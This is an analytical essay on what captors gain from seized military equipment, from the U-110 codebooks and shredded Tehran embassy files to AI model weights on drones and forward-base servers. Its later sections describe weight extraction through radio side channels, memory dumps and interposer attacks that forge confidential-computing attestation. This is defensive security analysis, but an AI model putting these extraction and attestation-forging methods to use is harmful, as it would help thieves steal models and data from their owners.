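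Sub-Lieutenant David Balme crossed to the submarine with eight men. Balme (1941) reported two days later, in *Boarding Primrose*, that they found the control room deserted, with the lights on and books and gear strewn about. They thought the boat might sink at any moment, so they formed a chain and passed up every book that was not obviously leisure reading. In the radio room nobody had tried to destroy anything, and the cipher machine was still plugged in. The telegraphist pressed some keys, thought the results peculiar and sent the machine up the hatch. The submarine settled so slowly that the boarders had about five hours to work.

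Balme thought that the Germans had destroyed nothing because they had set demolition charges and were sure the boat would sink at once. The prisoners' statements supported him, since none of them knew that anyone had boarded it. He was puzzled that both conning tower hatches were closed, since leaving them open would have let water in. Lemp seems to have realised the mistake, and he died trying to swim back to destroy the equipment and papers.

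The crew had relied on sinking alone, and they were already in the water when it failed. The EP-3's communications intelligence officer similarly left his material aboard because he expected the plane to ditch. Sinking is a good last step for whatever a crew cannot destroy in time, but having one man throw the codebooks overboard would have been a useful precaution.

The codebooks were valid for the next three months, according to a second account from the University of Oxford. How long they were useful for new messages depended on what Germany knew. Let V be the time before the captured keys expire, U the time before the owner learns of the loss, and R the time needed to issue new keys. The captor can read new traffic for

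the shorter of V and U + R.

Here V was about 90 days, and the British had all of that time because Germany did not find out about the capture. If Germany had learned of it after two days and needed ten more to distribute new keys (both figures are invented), the British would have had 12 days.

Britain therefore had good reason to keep U as long as possible. The escorts had put the survivors aboard other ships, where they could not see the boarding. According to the Royal Navy (2016), when King George VI gave Balme a medal later that year, he apologised that security prevented a higher one. The capture stayed secret until the mid-1970s.

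### The shredded papers in Tehran

The US embassy in Tehran had far more warning than a submarine under attack. A crowd had already occupied it for several hours in February 1979. On 21 October, two weeks before the takeover, the CIA's staff there learned by cable that President Carter would admit the deposed Shah to the United States. In *A First Tour Like No Other*, Daugherty recalls reading the cable with disbelief. He also writes that Carter asked his advisers what they would recommend when revolutionaries took the embassy staff hostage, and that none of them answered.

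Two weeks is ample time to destroy papers as a precaution, yet the embassy still held a large archive. *Documentary Pathology of the US Embassy Documents*, on oral-history.ir, reports an Iranian count of about 11,000 captured documents, most of them dating from 1961 onwards. The embassy can't have needed many papers from the early 1960s for its daily work in 1979.

Ahern (2023), in *Iran, A Protracted Stay, 1979–81*, describes the morning of 4 November from the office of the CIA station chief. Between 10 and 11 o'clock he noticed young Iranians wandering below his window. They looked harmless, so he went on dictating reports. As their numbers grew, he called the embassy's security staff. After hearing that some had demanded to be let in, he decided to destroy the station's small collection of papers.

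He and his assistant had a disintegrator, which turned paper into something like powder, and an old shredder, which cut it into thin strips. They knew that a patient person could reassemble the strips, so they began with the disintegrator. It stopped working after about a third of the papers. They checked the connections and the power outlet, found nothing wrong, and put the rest through the shredder.

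The strips gave little protection. A shredder that cuts strips 6 millimetres wide turns a sheet of US letter paper into 36 pieces, whereas the NSA's standard at the time called for thousands. Each strip also runs the full height of the page, so it crosses every line of text and has dozens of cut letters that can be matched to the next strip. According to Cabinet (2003), the occupiers worked with Iranian carpet weavers to piece the pages together and spent ten years translating and publishing the collection.

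The Harvard Crimson's *Iranian Documents* reported in January 1982 that bookshops in Tehran were selling a 12-volume set. *The Captured Documents* (Bird, 1985) put the number of volumes at 41 by February 1985, and the Taipei Times (2016) gives an eventual total of 77. These volumes are unusually good evidence of what a captor learned, because anybody can read them. But the counts do not separate reassembled pages from pages that were never shredded, so they cannot show how much a better shredder would have protected.

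The documents did most of their damage inside Iran. They revealed the CIA's attempts to recruit leading politicians, including Abol Hassan Bani-Sadr, the first president after the revolution. He denied working for the agency, but the allegations contributed to his decision to flee the country. Iran also executed a newspaper reporter who had been one of Ahern's sources, and Ahern still fears that the little information in the man's file may have identified him. Another of his sources, a tribal leader, was executed too, apparently for reasons unconnected with the CIA.

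Since any machine can break down, the papers that name people should go into the best one first.

### Blowing up the aircraft near Isfahan

The clearest recent case of successful destruction followed Iran's shooting down of an American F-15E fighter on 3 April 2026. To rescue one of its two crew members, US forces landed two MC-130J transport planes on farmland about 10 miles from his hiding place in the mountains. The planes carried small helicopters for the last part of the journey. In the official account, relayed by Altman and Newdick (2026) in *Everything We Now Know About The Operation To Rescue The F-15E WSO*, the planes got stuck in wet, sandy soil and lighter aircraft had to fetch everyone. The lighter aircraft could not carry the helicopters, so the Americans blew up the helicopters and the transport planes. They did this to keep sensitive equipment out of Iranian hands, according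 to The Aviationist's *New Details Emerge About Rescue Mission Deep Inside Iran* (2026).

These forces had advantages the embassy staff lacked. They held the ground and could decide when to leave. They also gained time by jamming electronics and bombing the roads to the landing site, where satellite images show evenly spaced craters. They were willing to destroy whole aircraft, so nobody had to work out under pressure which equipment held secrets.

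Some pieces survived. *Iran displays wreckage of downed US and Israeli aircraft* (Lendon and Yee, 2026) reported that in August Iran displayed what appeared to be MC-130J engines. The United States has sold the basic C-130J transport to many countries, so the engines are probably among the MC-130J's least secret parts. Eight months after the rescue, Iran had not publicly shown that it learned anything from the wreckage. The destruction therefore probably succeeded, though a laboratory may have useful fragments that Iran prefers not to display.

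### What Iran learned from the RQ-170

In December 2011 Iran obtained an RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone that the CIA was using to watch Iranian nuclear facilities. Iran said it had brought the drone down electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. Iranian television showed the drone almost intact. The robotics expert Peter Singer explained in *AP source* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2011) that the RQ-170 is programmed to circle or land if it loses its communications link. This saves an expensive aircraft over friendly territory, but it may have let Iran capture this one intact.

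American officials feared that others could work out the composition of the radar-deflecting paint or copy the cameras. Singer was more concerned about an advanced radar the drone had carried on earlier flights. The officials were less worried about recorded data, because such drones store little and encrypt what they store.

Iran's most detailed claim was about that data. In April 2012 General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guards said that his experts had recovered part of what had been erased. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012) lists his examples. He said the drone had gone to California on 16 October 2010 for technical work and to Kandahar on 18 November, and that its sensors had been tested in Los Angeles that December. He also said it had flown over Osama bin Laden's compound two weeks before the raid that killed him.

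The dates are more persuasive than a general boast, since the Americans could check them. But Hajizadeh risked little by giving them, because the Defense Department does not comment on intelligence matters. Iran could plausibly have recovered some erased data, since storage chips often keep old copies. Even correct dates would not show that Iran could read the drone's surveillance video, because it may have read only an unencrypted maintenance log.

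By the end of 2012, Iran was claiming to have decoded all the data. As proof, it offered an account of the drone's missions that conflicted with widely published American reports, according to emptywheel's *Iran Claims to Have Decoded All Data from Captured ScanEagle and RQ-170*.

The claim to have copied the aircraft has better support. Iran showed a lookalike in 2014 and an armed version, the Saeqeh, in 2016. In February 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had flown from Syria. An Israeli general called it a copy of the RQ-170 but declined to say how well it was made, according to C4ISRNET's *Israel Air Force says seized Iranian drone is a knockoff*. So Iran built an aircraft of this shape that could fly a real mission.

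How much more it copied is unclear. The Day's *The drone shot down by Israel was an Iranian copy* reported that the Israeli military gave the drone's wingspan as about 85 feet (26 metres), compared with 66 feet (20 metres) for the RQ-170. The analyst Tal Inbar said that one of Iran's versions had a piston engine and a propeller, and he saw no trail of hot air from a jet in the Israeli video. Israel tracked the drone from the area where it took off, so it was not very stealthy on that flight. Iranian engineers could have copied the outline from photographs alone. Having the aircraft probably helped them with the structure and controls, but no public evidence shows that they reproduced the paint, cameras or radar.

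In November 2026 Ali Balali, an adviser to the Revolutionary Guards, made a similar claim, saying that Iranian experts were reverse-engineering captured American equipment, according to Press TV's *Iran reverse-engineering captured US military equipment* (2026). Sputnik's *Iran Uses Captured US Weapons as Sample for Own Developments* (2026) quotes him as saying that this included equipment from the fighting of June 2025. Iran has wreckage to study, but its descriptions are not always reliable. The EurAsian Times' *Iran Downs Chinese Wing Loong II Over Shiraz* (2026) reports that independent analysts identified the remains of a supposed American Reaper drone as a Chinese model.

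### What an owner can do after a loss

Owners seldom know at first what the captor has, so they have to decide whether to assume the worst. If leaving a captured set of keys in use would be 100 times as bad as replacing it, replacement is worthwhile when the chance of capture exceeds 1 percent. If a captured codebook would do the same harm but replacing it is 30 times as burdensome as replacing the keys, the threshold is 30 percent, and an optimistic admiral may persuade himself that the risk is lower. Germany's losses in 1914 and 1941 show how damaging that optimism can be.

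Replacing captured keys helps only if they have not yet expired, and the United States did it promptly in 1968 and 2001. It does not protect messages that the captor has already recorded or secrets that do not expire.

**Recovering or destroying the wreck** works best before the captor arrives. When the RQ-170 went down, American officials knew at once that it was in eastern Iran, and they initially believed Iran had not noticed. Fox News reported that they considered sending a team to retrieve it, sending a team to blow it up, and bombing it from the air. They rejected all three because Iran might have called the operation an act of war. The choice was defensible, but it left the drone for Iran to find. Once a captor has moved a machine indoors, the owner has to find the building and risk killing people inside, and an attack cannot recover data or parts that have gone elsewhere. Washington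 later asked for the drone back, and Iran refused.

In 2026 American strikes destroyed one of Iran's copies, the Shahed-171, according to UNN's *US destroyed Iranian Shahed-171, created after capture of secret RQ-170 drone*. This removed an aircraft from Iran's arsenal 15 years after the capture, but Iranian engineers kept what they had learned from the American drone.

**Changing tactics** remains useful for much longer. In May 2017 the US Army added the RQ-170 to its manual for recognising aircraft by sight, which suggests that its soldiers might meet Iranian copies. When the secret is a person's identity, the equivalent step is to warn that person or get them out, which takes preparation. When Ahern took over the sources in Tehran, the only emergency arrangements he found were telephone numbers from before the revolution, and after 4 November he was a prisoner.

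**Assessing the damage** shows the owner which codes, equipment and methods to change. It is slow when the best witnesses are in captivity, as the embassy staff were for 444 days, but the captor's own publications may help. Reading the Tehran volumes was more useful than seizing them. The FBI took copies from travellers entering the United States, but this could not keep the contents from Iran or from anyone who had bought a set in Tehran.

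### Why failures are better recorded than successes

If a captor finds only ash and an empty safe, it has nothing to publish, and the owner has little reason to investigate. After a serious loss, by contrast, the owner conducts interviews and laboratory tests and writes a long report, which may eventually leak or be declassified. Most of what outsiders know about the Pueblo and the EP-3 comes from such reports.

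An invented example shows how far this could distort the record. Suppose that crews destroy everything important in 80 of 100 losses and fail in the other 20. If historians learn of 5 percent of the successes and half of the failures, they will know of 4 successes and 10 failures. They would then estimate a failure rate of 71 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

The war with Iran has caused many losses, but there is little public information about most of them. *US F-16 crashes near Iran* (Bickerton, 2026) cites a congressional count of 81 American aircraft, many of them drones, damaged or destroyed between 28 February and 5 October. The demolition near Isfahan is well known because it was part of a dramatic rescue that the president described to reporters. If a drone erased its keys before it crashed, there may be no public record of the erasure.

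Some failures are also missing from the record, because a captor who is reading the owner's messages keeps the capture secret so that the owner will feel safe. For about thirty years after 1941, a historian using public sources would probably have wrongly listed U-110 as a submarine that sank with its secret material still aboard.

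## Where a captor could find an AI model's weights

Anyone with a copy of an AI model's weights can run the model, as with the analysis software on the EP-3's laptop. The only other things a captor needs are computers and the model's architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of its layers. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, pointed out that he might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The report cited a training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimate that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words).

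A model's storage size is the number of weights multiplied by the size of each one. The common 16-bit formats use two bytes per weight, and developers can often compress this to one byte or half a byte with little loss of quality.

| Model | Weights | Size | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, which classifies images | 5.3 million | 11 megabytes at two bytes each | Almost any drone or camera |
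| Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model | 1.2 billion | 2.5 gigabytes at two bytes each | Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with 8 gigabytes of memory |
| GPT-3, a large language model from 2020 | 175 billion | 350 gigabytes at two bytes each | Two data-center chips with 288 gigabytes each |
| Kimi K3, a large language model from 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each | A server with eight such chips |

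### From the drive to the arithmetic units

When a machine is off, its drive holds the weights as files, which a careful owner encrypts. To start the model, the machine obtains the key, decrypts the files and usually puts the weights in host memory, the working memory of its ordinary processor. It then copies them to the memory of its accelerators, chips built for the arithmetic of AI models, such as graphics processors (GPUs). The weights stay there while the model is in use. For each token, each accelerator moves the weights it needs into its arithmetic units, a small portion at a time, and multiplies them by the data.

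Ordinary arithmetic units work on unencrypted numbers, so the machine has to decrypt the weights before they reach those units. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for AI companies, names the compute cores and accelerator memory as places where data is unencrypted during computation. Host memory is usually unencrypted too, and RAND lists copying it as a way around an encrypted drive.

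The following table assumes an encrypted drive and ordinary, unencrypted memory:

| Place | Running | Suspended | Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Encrypted | Encrypted, apart from stray copies | Encrypted, apart from stray copies |
| Host memory | Readable while the model loads, and often afterwards | Readable | Fades within seconds or minutes |
| Accelerator memory | Readable | Usually loses power, but software may have saved the contents elsewhere | Fades within seconds or minutes |
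| Arithmetic units | Readable in small portions | Empty | Empty |

A suspended machine is easy to mistake for one that is off. It keeps its host memory powered so that it can wake quickly, and that memory often holds the drive's encryption key. Before a separate graphics processor loses power, the software may save the contents of the processor's memory to host memory or the drive. If that part of the drive is unencrypted, any weights saved there remain readable even after the battery runs out.

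Stray copies can also remain in crash reports or backups, or as versions that an engineer converted to another format and forgot. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that AI companies sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops.

Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that decrypt the weights themselves, so that host memory never holds a readable copy. A captor could still find readable weights in the accelerator's memory and arithmetic units.

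### What capture yields in three deployments

A drone or vehicle can carry a small model on a single board, where the processor and the accelerator often share one memory. A captor gets the whole model, though it may do only one job, such as recognising vehicles from the air. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026) counts drones and autonomous vehicles among the devices most open to physical attack, because outsiders can often get hold of them and many have little tamper protection.

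The drone has to start its model without anyone typing in a password, so the key is normally stored on the board as well. The crew could instead load the key before takeoff into memory that loses its contents without power. A crash that cuts the power would then erase the key, but so would a brief power failure in flight, and the drone would have to continue without its model.

A server at a forward base can hold a far more capable model. The server probably also holds the documents and questions that staff have given the model, which may be more urgent to protect than the weights. If staff use the model to plan operations, for example, a captor could find next week's plans in its records.

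A tablet or terminal that only sends questions to a distant data center holds no weights. Its captor gets stored conversations and the credentials for logging in, which are a replaceable secret because the owner can cancel them. Until then he can question the model. RAND also lists distillation as a threat, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. If the terminal receives 50 tokens a second and the owner takes ten hours to cancel its access, the captor can collect

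50 × 36,000 = 1.8 million tokens,

or about 1.4 million words. That could reveal a lot about a narrow subject, but it is very little material for copying a large model. A limit on the number of questions per user would reduce it further.

| Deployment | Weights the captor gets | Other secrets | What the owner can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone or vehicle | A small, specialised model | Recorded images, mission data | Retrain the model in the remaining drones |
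| Server at a forward base | A large model | Users' documents and questions | Refuse to send the key, if the server does not hold it |
| Terminal | None | Stored conversations, credentials | Cancel the credentials |

The terminal is by far the safest of the three to lose, but it is useless without a connection. An enemy close enough to capture it may also be able to jam its signal or locate it from its transmissions. Commanders therefore have the most reason to want the weights stored on site in the places where an enemy is most likely to capture them.

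### A seized server

In a hypothetical example, a server at a forward base runs a model with a trillion one-byte weights, which take up one terabyte. The server keeps an encrypted copy of the weights on its drives and splits the decrypted weights across eight accelerators, with 125 gigabytes in each. Attackers enter the base while the model is running.

The staff could clear the readable copies very quickly. A current accelerator can write to its own memory at about 8 terabytes a second, so overwriting 125 gigabytes takes

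0.125 ÷ 8 ≈ 0.016 seconds,

and all eight can do it at once. Host memory is slower but should need only a few seconds. The size of the model is therefore no obstacle to erasing it from memory, provided that someone has installed a command for this and gives it in time.

If nobody shuts the server down, the captor finds it running with the weights in its memory. With administrator access, he could send the full terabyte of weights over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection in 80 seconds. Otherwise, he can try to keep the power on while specialists look for another way in.

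Now suppose that someone cuts the power first. The contents of memory fade, though more slowly in the cold. Accelerator memory is also in the same package as the processor, so the captor can't pull it out and move it to another machine as he could with a memory module. The encrypted files stay on the drives, and what he can do with them depends on where the key is:

| Location of the key | Server still running | Power cut and later restored |
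|---|---|---|
| A security chip in the server that releases it automatically | Weights in memory | The server decrypts the weights again |
| A token carried by an officer | Weights in memory | The captor needs the token |
| Headquarters | Weights in memory | Encrypted files only, if headquarters refuses to send the key |

If the decryption key is stored in the server, cutting the power delays a captor very little. Once the power is back, a server whose drives deliver 10 gigabytes a second can reload a one-terabyte model in 100 seconds. The captor may still have to get past the login screen, but the weights are back in memory, where he can attack them.

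Keeping the key at headquarters gives much better protection, but headquarters has to learn of the capture before it sends the key to the server. The base also needs a working link to headquarters whenever it restarts the server. If the power fails during an attack, the base might lose both the link and the model. An owner who puts a spare key in the base's safe to avoid this relies on the staff to destroy that key.

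Even in the best case, the captor keeps the encrypted files, which he can decrypt if he later gets the key, and eight accelerators that can run other models.

### Recovering weights from a working device

A captured device may run a model but have no interface for reading its weights. Researchers have tried to recover weights from side channels such as radio emissions.

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) studied two small Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. An image-recognition network multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results one after another, so each running total depends on only one or a few new weights. An attacker who knows the inputs can guess a weight, calculate the total it would produce, and check the guess against the board's radio emissions over millions of runs.

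The attack needs unrestricted physical access to a working device, an identical one to practise on, and knowledge of the model's architecture. The researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from the Jetson Nano, in two layers of a variant of EfficientNet-B0, after ten days of measurement and up to 20 million recordings. They recovered 316 parameters from the Orin Nano, in one layer. They judged that they lacked the computing resources to extract a full model but that a state would have them.

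Their figure of six minutes of computing per weight shows why. At that rate, the 5.3 million weights of EfficientNet-B0 would take

5.3 million × 6 minutes ≈ 60 years

on one machine, or about 22 days on a thousand. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and recommended that users follow its guidelines for preventing physical access, which is no help to the owner of a captured drone.

The estimate now looks too favourable to the attacker. The networks in the experiment had random weights, not trained ones. In November 2026, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on BarraCUDA, simulated an attack on a trained EfficientNet-B0 in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*. They chose a noise level that reproduced the earlier results, used 12.24 million simulated recordings, and let errors in one layer affect the next. They exactly recovered only about a third of the 864 weights in the first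 layer and 5 of the 288 in the second.

Two properties of trained networks cause much of the attacker's difficulty. A network discards information as it works, so its later layers receive less varied data, and the attacker has less to compare his guesses with. Rounding also hides differences between weights. In the 16-bit format these networks use, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125, so adding either 0.001 or 0.003 to 8 gives 8, and the attacker cannot tell which one the device added.

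Even without any noise, the number of recordings needed to copy a network grew roughly exponentially with its number of layers. Fewer than ten recordings were enough to recover an AES key, but making a working copy of an eight-layer network took 5,000. An 11-layer network took 20,000, and 200,000 were not enough for one with 21 layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers, which are more complicated than the ones in these networks.

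Qaiss and colleagues knew of no attack that had recovered every layer of a realistically deep and complex trained model from such devices. In a July 2026 survey, Mohammadi and colleagues report that an attack called NNLeak extracted full models. Both statements can be true if NNLeak's targets were simpler, but the disagreement is a reason not to treat full extraction as impossible.

A captor may not need an exact copy. In the simulations without noise, approximate copies of the smaller networks matched the originals' accuracy with far fewer recordings than exact copies required. Recovering only the early layers also reduced the data needed to train an equivalent model and made it easier to design altered images that fooled the original. That last result may be the most useful to someone who wants to hide tanks from a drone's camera.

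Language models are a newer target. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) were the first to extract weights from Tensor Cores, the specialised arithmetic units that most AI software now uses. They did this on an Orin Nano with a two-layer image network. They also detected traces of the weights of Llama 3.2 1B in emissions from a desktop graphics processor, one metre away and through glass. To identify a weight, they needed two million recordings and had to assume they already knew seven related weights, so they did not consider the long-range attack practical yet.

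Kraken also describes an easier target. Many organisations adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights. A captor who recognises the public model can download it and extract only the additions. If an organisation has added 10 million weights to a model with a billion, he has about 99 percent fewer weights to extract. This also helps the owner, who has much less to erase or keep elsewhere.

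Two papers from October 2026 have narrower aims. *Guess My Weight* (2026) is about recovering a single 32-bit weight exactly, and *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) is about recovering users' prompts and the model's answers rather than its weights. If a command tablet with its own small model were captured, the conversations might be a greater loss than the weights.

On a device with little protection, a captor would try to read the weights from the drive or memory before attempting a side-channel attack. Side channels matter more once the owner has blocked those routes, and even then RAND considers them more useful for stealing the encryption key, which at 256 bits is about 30 billion times smaller than a terabyte of weights.

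### How long captured weights stay valuable

An owner can cancel a captured cryptographic key but not captured weights, because the copy runs on the captor's computers and needs nothing from the owner. The owner can train a better model, but the captured one still works as well as it did before. RAND cites two AI models that leaked in 2023 and 2024, at least one of them among the most capable of its time, and describes such leaks as irreversible.

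A captured model's weights lose value as better models become available to everyone. Developers of "open-weight" models let anyone download the weights, whereas developers of closed models keep them secret. A captured closed model gives its captor a general advantage only until he can download one as good. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models by their scores on a benchmark index. It put GLM-5.2, then the best open-weight model, about three months behind the first closed model with the same score. Over time the gap has ranged from about two months to nearly ten.

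Another estimate, by the research group Epoch AI, is an average gap of four months since January 2026. According to *How far behind are open models?*, open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide to what a captor would gain, because developers can tune their models to public tests.

If g is the gap and a is the time since the captured model's release, the captor's remaining advantage is

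g − a.

If a seized server holds a commercial model released six months ago and the gap is three months, the captor could have downloaded an equally good model three months before the seizure. If the gap is nine months, the seizure gives him a three-month advantage. If the server instead holds a model that its developer will not release for another six months, a is −6 and the advantage lasts between 9 and 15 months.

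Delaying a captor by a year may therefore be enough to protect the general abilities of a commercial model, though it would be far too short for most weapon designs. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that the gap between closed and open models could also widen, because closed developers could train directly on feedback from their users, which others cannot obtain.

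Secret training data creates a larger exception. Suppose a navy trains a model to identify submarines from 20 years of its own sonar recordings. Open-weight developers do not have those recordings, so progress in general models may never produce a substitute. The usual estimates of the gap do not apply because they come from tests of general ability such as mathematics and programming.

The weights may also contain some of the secrets. Mohammadi and colleagues warn that models can retain parts of their training data, especially after training on small, sensitive datasets. If an intelligence agency adapts a model to its own reports, a captor might extract names or passages from the weights years later. The capture would then resemble the loss of the files in Tehran, and a better public model would not reduce the harm.

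A captor can also use a captured drone's model to find out what it fails to detect. For example, he can test thousands of camouflage patterns on the model and paint his vehicles with the most effective one. The owner can limit this by retraining the models on drones still in service, but a small update may not be enough because patterns that evade one model often evade similar ones.

### RAND's security levels and what followed

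RAND's 2024 study gave AI companies a common scale for the security of their weights. The researchers interviewed about 30 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The second of these has a precedent, since soldiers broke into data centers across Myanmar during the 2021 coup. Five security levels (SLs) describe the attackers that a system can probably stop:

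- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state agencies.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, and expected that companies would need years of work and help from the national security agencies to reach it.

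The scale suits a guarded data center better than a forward base, because several of the measures at its higher levels rely on the weights being too large to copy out quickly. If hardware limits the data leaving a building to one megabyte a second, a thief on the network needs more than 11 days to steal a terabyte, but a captor can avoid that limit by carrying away the drives.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the scale to knowledge of how to build better models, which can leak in a short conversation. *AI Integrity* (2026) applies similar levels to protecting models from secret alteration. Such protection would matter to an owner who recovers a captured drone and wants to use it again.

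The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that includes security staff from AI companies, has worked since March 2025 on making the highest security level, SL5, achievable. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, appeared in March 2026. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

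Unlike most advice to AI companies, the draft calls for anti-tamper protection of the chips that do the computing. The protection should cover every place where secret data is unencrypted and may include zeroization when a sensor detects tampering. But Thiergart and colleagues also note that commercial makers exclude physical attacks from the threats they design their accelerators to resist.

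## Protecting AI chips and servers from someone who holds them

Newer commercial accelerators support confidential computing, a set of processor features that keep data encrypted outside the chip and isolated from the machine's operator. Cloud companies offer it to customers who don't want the cloud's staff to read their data. A captor is in much the same position as a dishonest data center technician, except that he doesn't have to hide what he does or put the server back together.

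### Confidential computing step by step

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI accelerators, introduced the feature with its H100. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) is the company's own description of the design. Nvidia keeps many details secret, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs more of the design from driver code, patents and experiments.

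The accelerator depends on a main processor with a matching feature, such as Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. This processor runs a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory it encrypts with a key that the operator never gets. Suppose a headquarters wants to run its model on a server at a forward base:

1. **The built-in secret.** During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different private key into each accelerator's fuses and destroys all other copies. Only a security processor inside the chip can read it.
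2. **Start-up.** The accelerator loads only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It combines its built-in secret with measurements of that firmware to produce a second key for signing reports.
3. **Encrypted links.** The virtual machine and the accelerator agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it, 44 of them on an H100. They encrypt the data they exchange and number the messages, so nobody can replay an old one.
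4. **Attestation.** The virtual machine sends the accelerator a random number, and the accelerator returns a signed report that includes it. The report holds 64 measurements, which the checking software compares with values published by Nvidia. The software also asks whether Nvidia has revoked any of the chip's certificates. The main processor produces a similar report about the virtual machine.
5. **Release of the key.** If the reports are in order, headquarters sends the key for the model, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory.
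6. **Isolated memory.** The virtual machine encrypts the weights again for the journey to the accelerator, which decrypts them into a region of its own memory that the operator can't reach.

Gu and colleagues tested the isolation by trying to read all of an H100's control registers from outside. The share that returned a nonzero value was 7.94 percent without confidential computing and 0.02 percent, or 1,042 registers, with it. Nvidia has not published what those 1,042 registers do.

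When an accelerator resets, it loses its session keys and locks its memory until the firmware has wiped it, which prevents a cold boot attack. A base with no outside connection can check the reports on site, but Nertney warns that the base's list of revoked certificates may be out of date.

Confidential computing causes little slowdown when the software is well configured. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on eight accelerators of the newer Blackwell generation and found that it slowed the use of a model by about 1 to 3 percent and training by 10 to 13 percent. With poorly configured software, the slowdown was 30 to 40 percent. They measured only performance and assumed that the protection was secure.

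### What the makers say about physical access

| Part of the server | Protection | Makers' position on physical attack |
|---|---|---|
| Link between main processor and accelerator | Encrypted | Nvidia intends it to resist taps |
| Links between accelerators | Unencrypted on the H100, encrypted on Blackwell | Nvidia intends the encryption to resist taps |
| Main processor's memory | Encrypted | Intel and AMD exclude taps |
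| Accelerator's memory | Isolated, but unencrypted on the H100 | Excluded if the attacker opens the package |
| Inside of the chips | Unencrypted during computation | Excluded |

Nvidia's white paper for the H100 covers "basic physical attacks", meaning devices that tap the connections between chips, but excludes "sophisticated" ones. Gu and colleagues count opening the package to probe the accelerator's memory among the excluded attacks, and consider it difficult and likely to ruin the chip. The captor would also have to do it while the chip was running, because the weights fade from memory without power. If the model is split across eight accelerators, he would have to succeed on all eight to get the whole model.

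Accounts of the newer accelerators are less clear about whether memory is encrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the Blackwell generation encrypts the accelerator's memory as well as the links. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights in memory as encrypted, but they measured the overhead of encryption only on links. An owner whose plans depend on memory encryption should ask Nvidia specifically about it.

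The main processor's memory is the weakest point. Nvidia's white paper lists tapping this memory among the attacks that cannot leak data. But Nvidia relies on Intel or AMD to encrypt the memory, and neither company promises protection against such taps.

### Cheap attacks on encrypted memory

In 2025 and 2026, researchers published four attacks on that memory. In each, the attacker controls the server's software and fits a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and the motherboard, both of which a captor can do.

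The attacks exploit two compromises that Intel and AMD made so that they could encrypt large memories. Their server processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same ciphertext, so an observer can recognise repeated values. The processors also can't detect when someone replaces the data in memory with an older version. Intel's earlier design for personal computers avoided the first weakness but protected at most 512 megabytes, whereas the server version can protect a terabyte.

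| Attack | Systems affected | Equipment cost | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Forged attestation |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Stolen keys and forged attestation |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | $159 in parts | Altered memory and, on TDX, forged attestation |

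SGX is an Intel feature that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines, and DDR5 is the successor to DDR4 memory.

Battering RAM redirects the processor's requests to parts of memory that the attacker controls. KU Leuven, where some of its inventors work, stresses that brief access to the motherboard is enough. WireTap only observes the traffic between the processor and memory. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that WireTap's inventors obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes, and used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and receive the network's secret.

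Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended this to current servers in *TEE.fail*. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts with tweezers and a soldering iron. They extracted the key that vouches for an Intel processor from a fully updated machine, and could then sign attestation reports for software running without any protection. Because they could forge the main processor's report, they also passed Nvidia's attestation without breaking into the accelerator, by presenting a genuine report from one in a different computer.

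The chip makers did not offer a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its products are not meant to resist such attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures for the same reason. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reported that Nvidia had acknowledged the problem and was preparing a statement.

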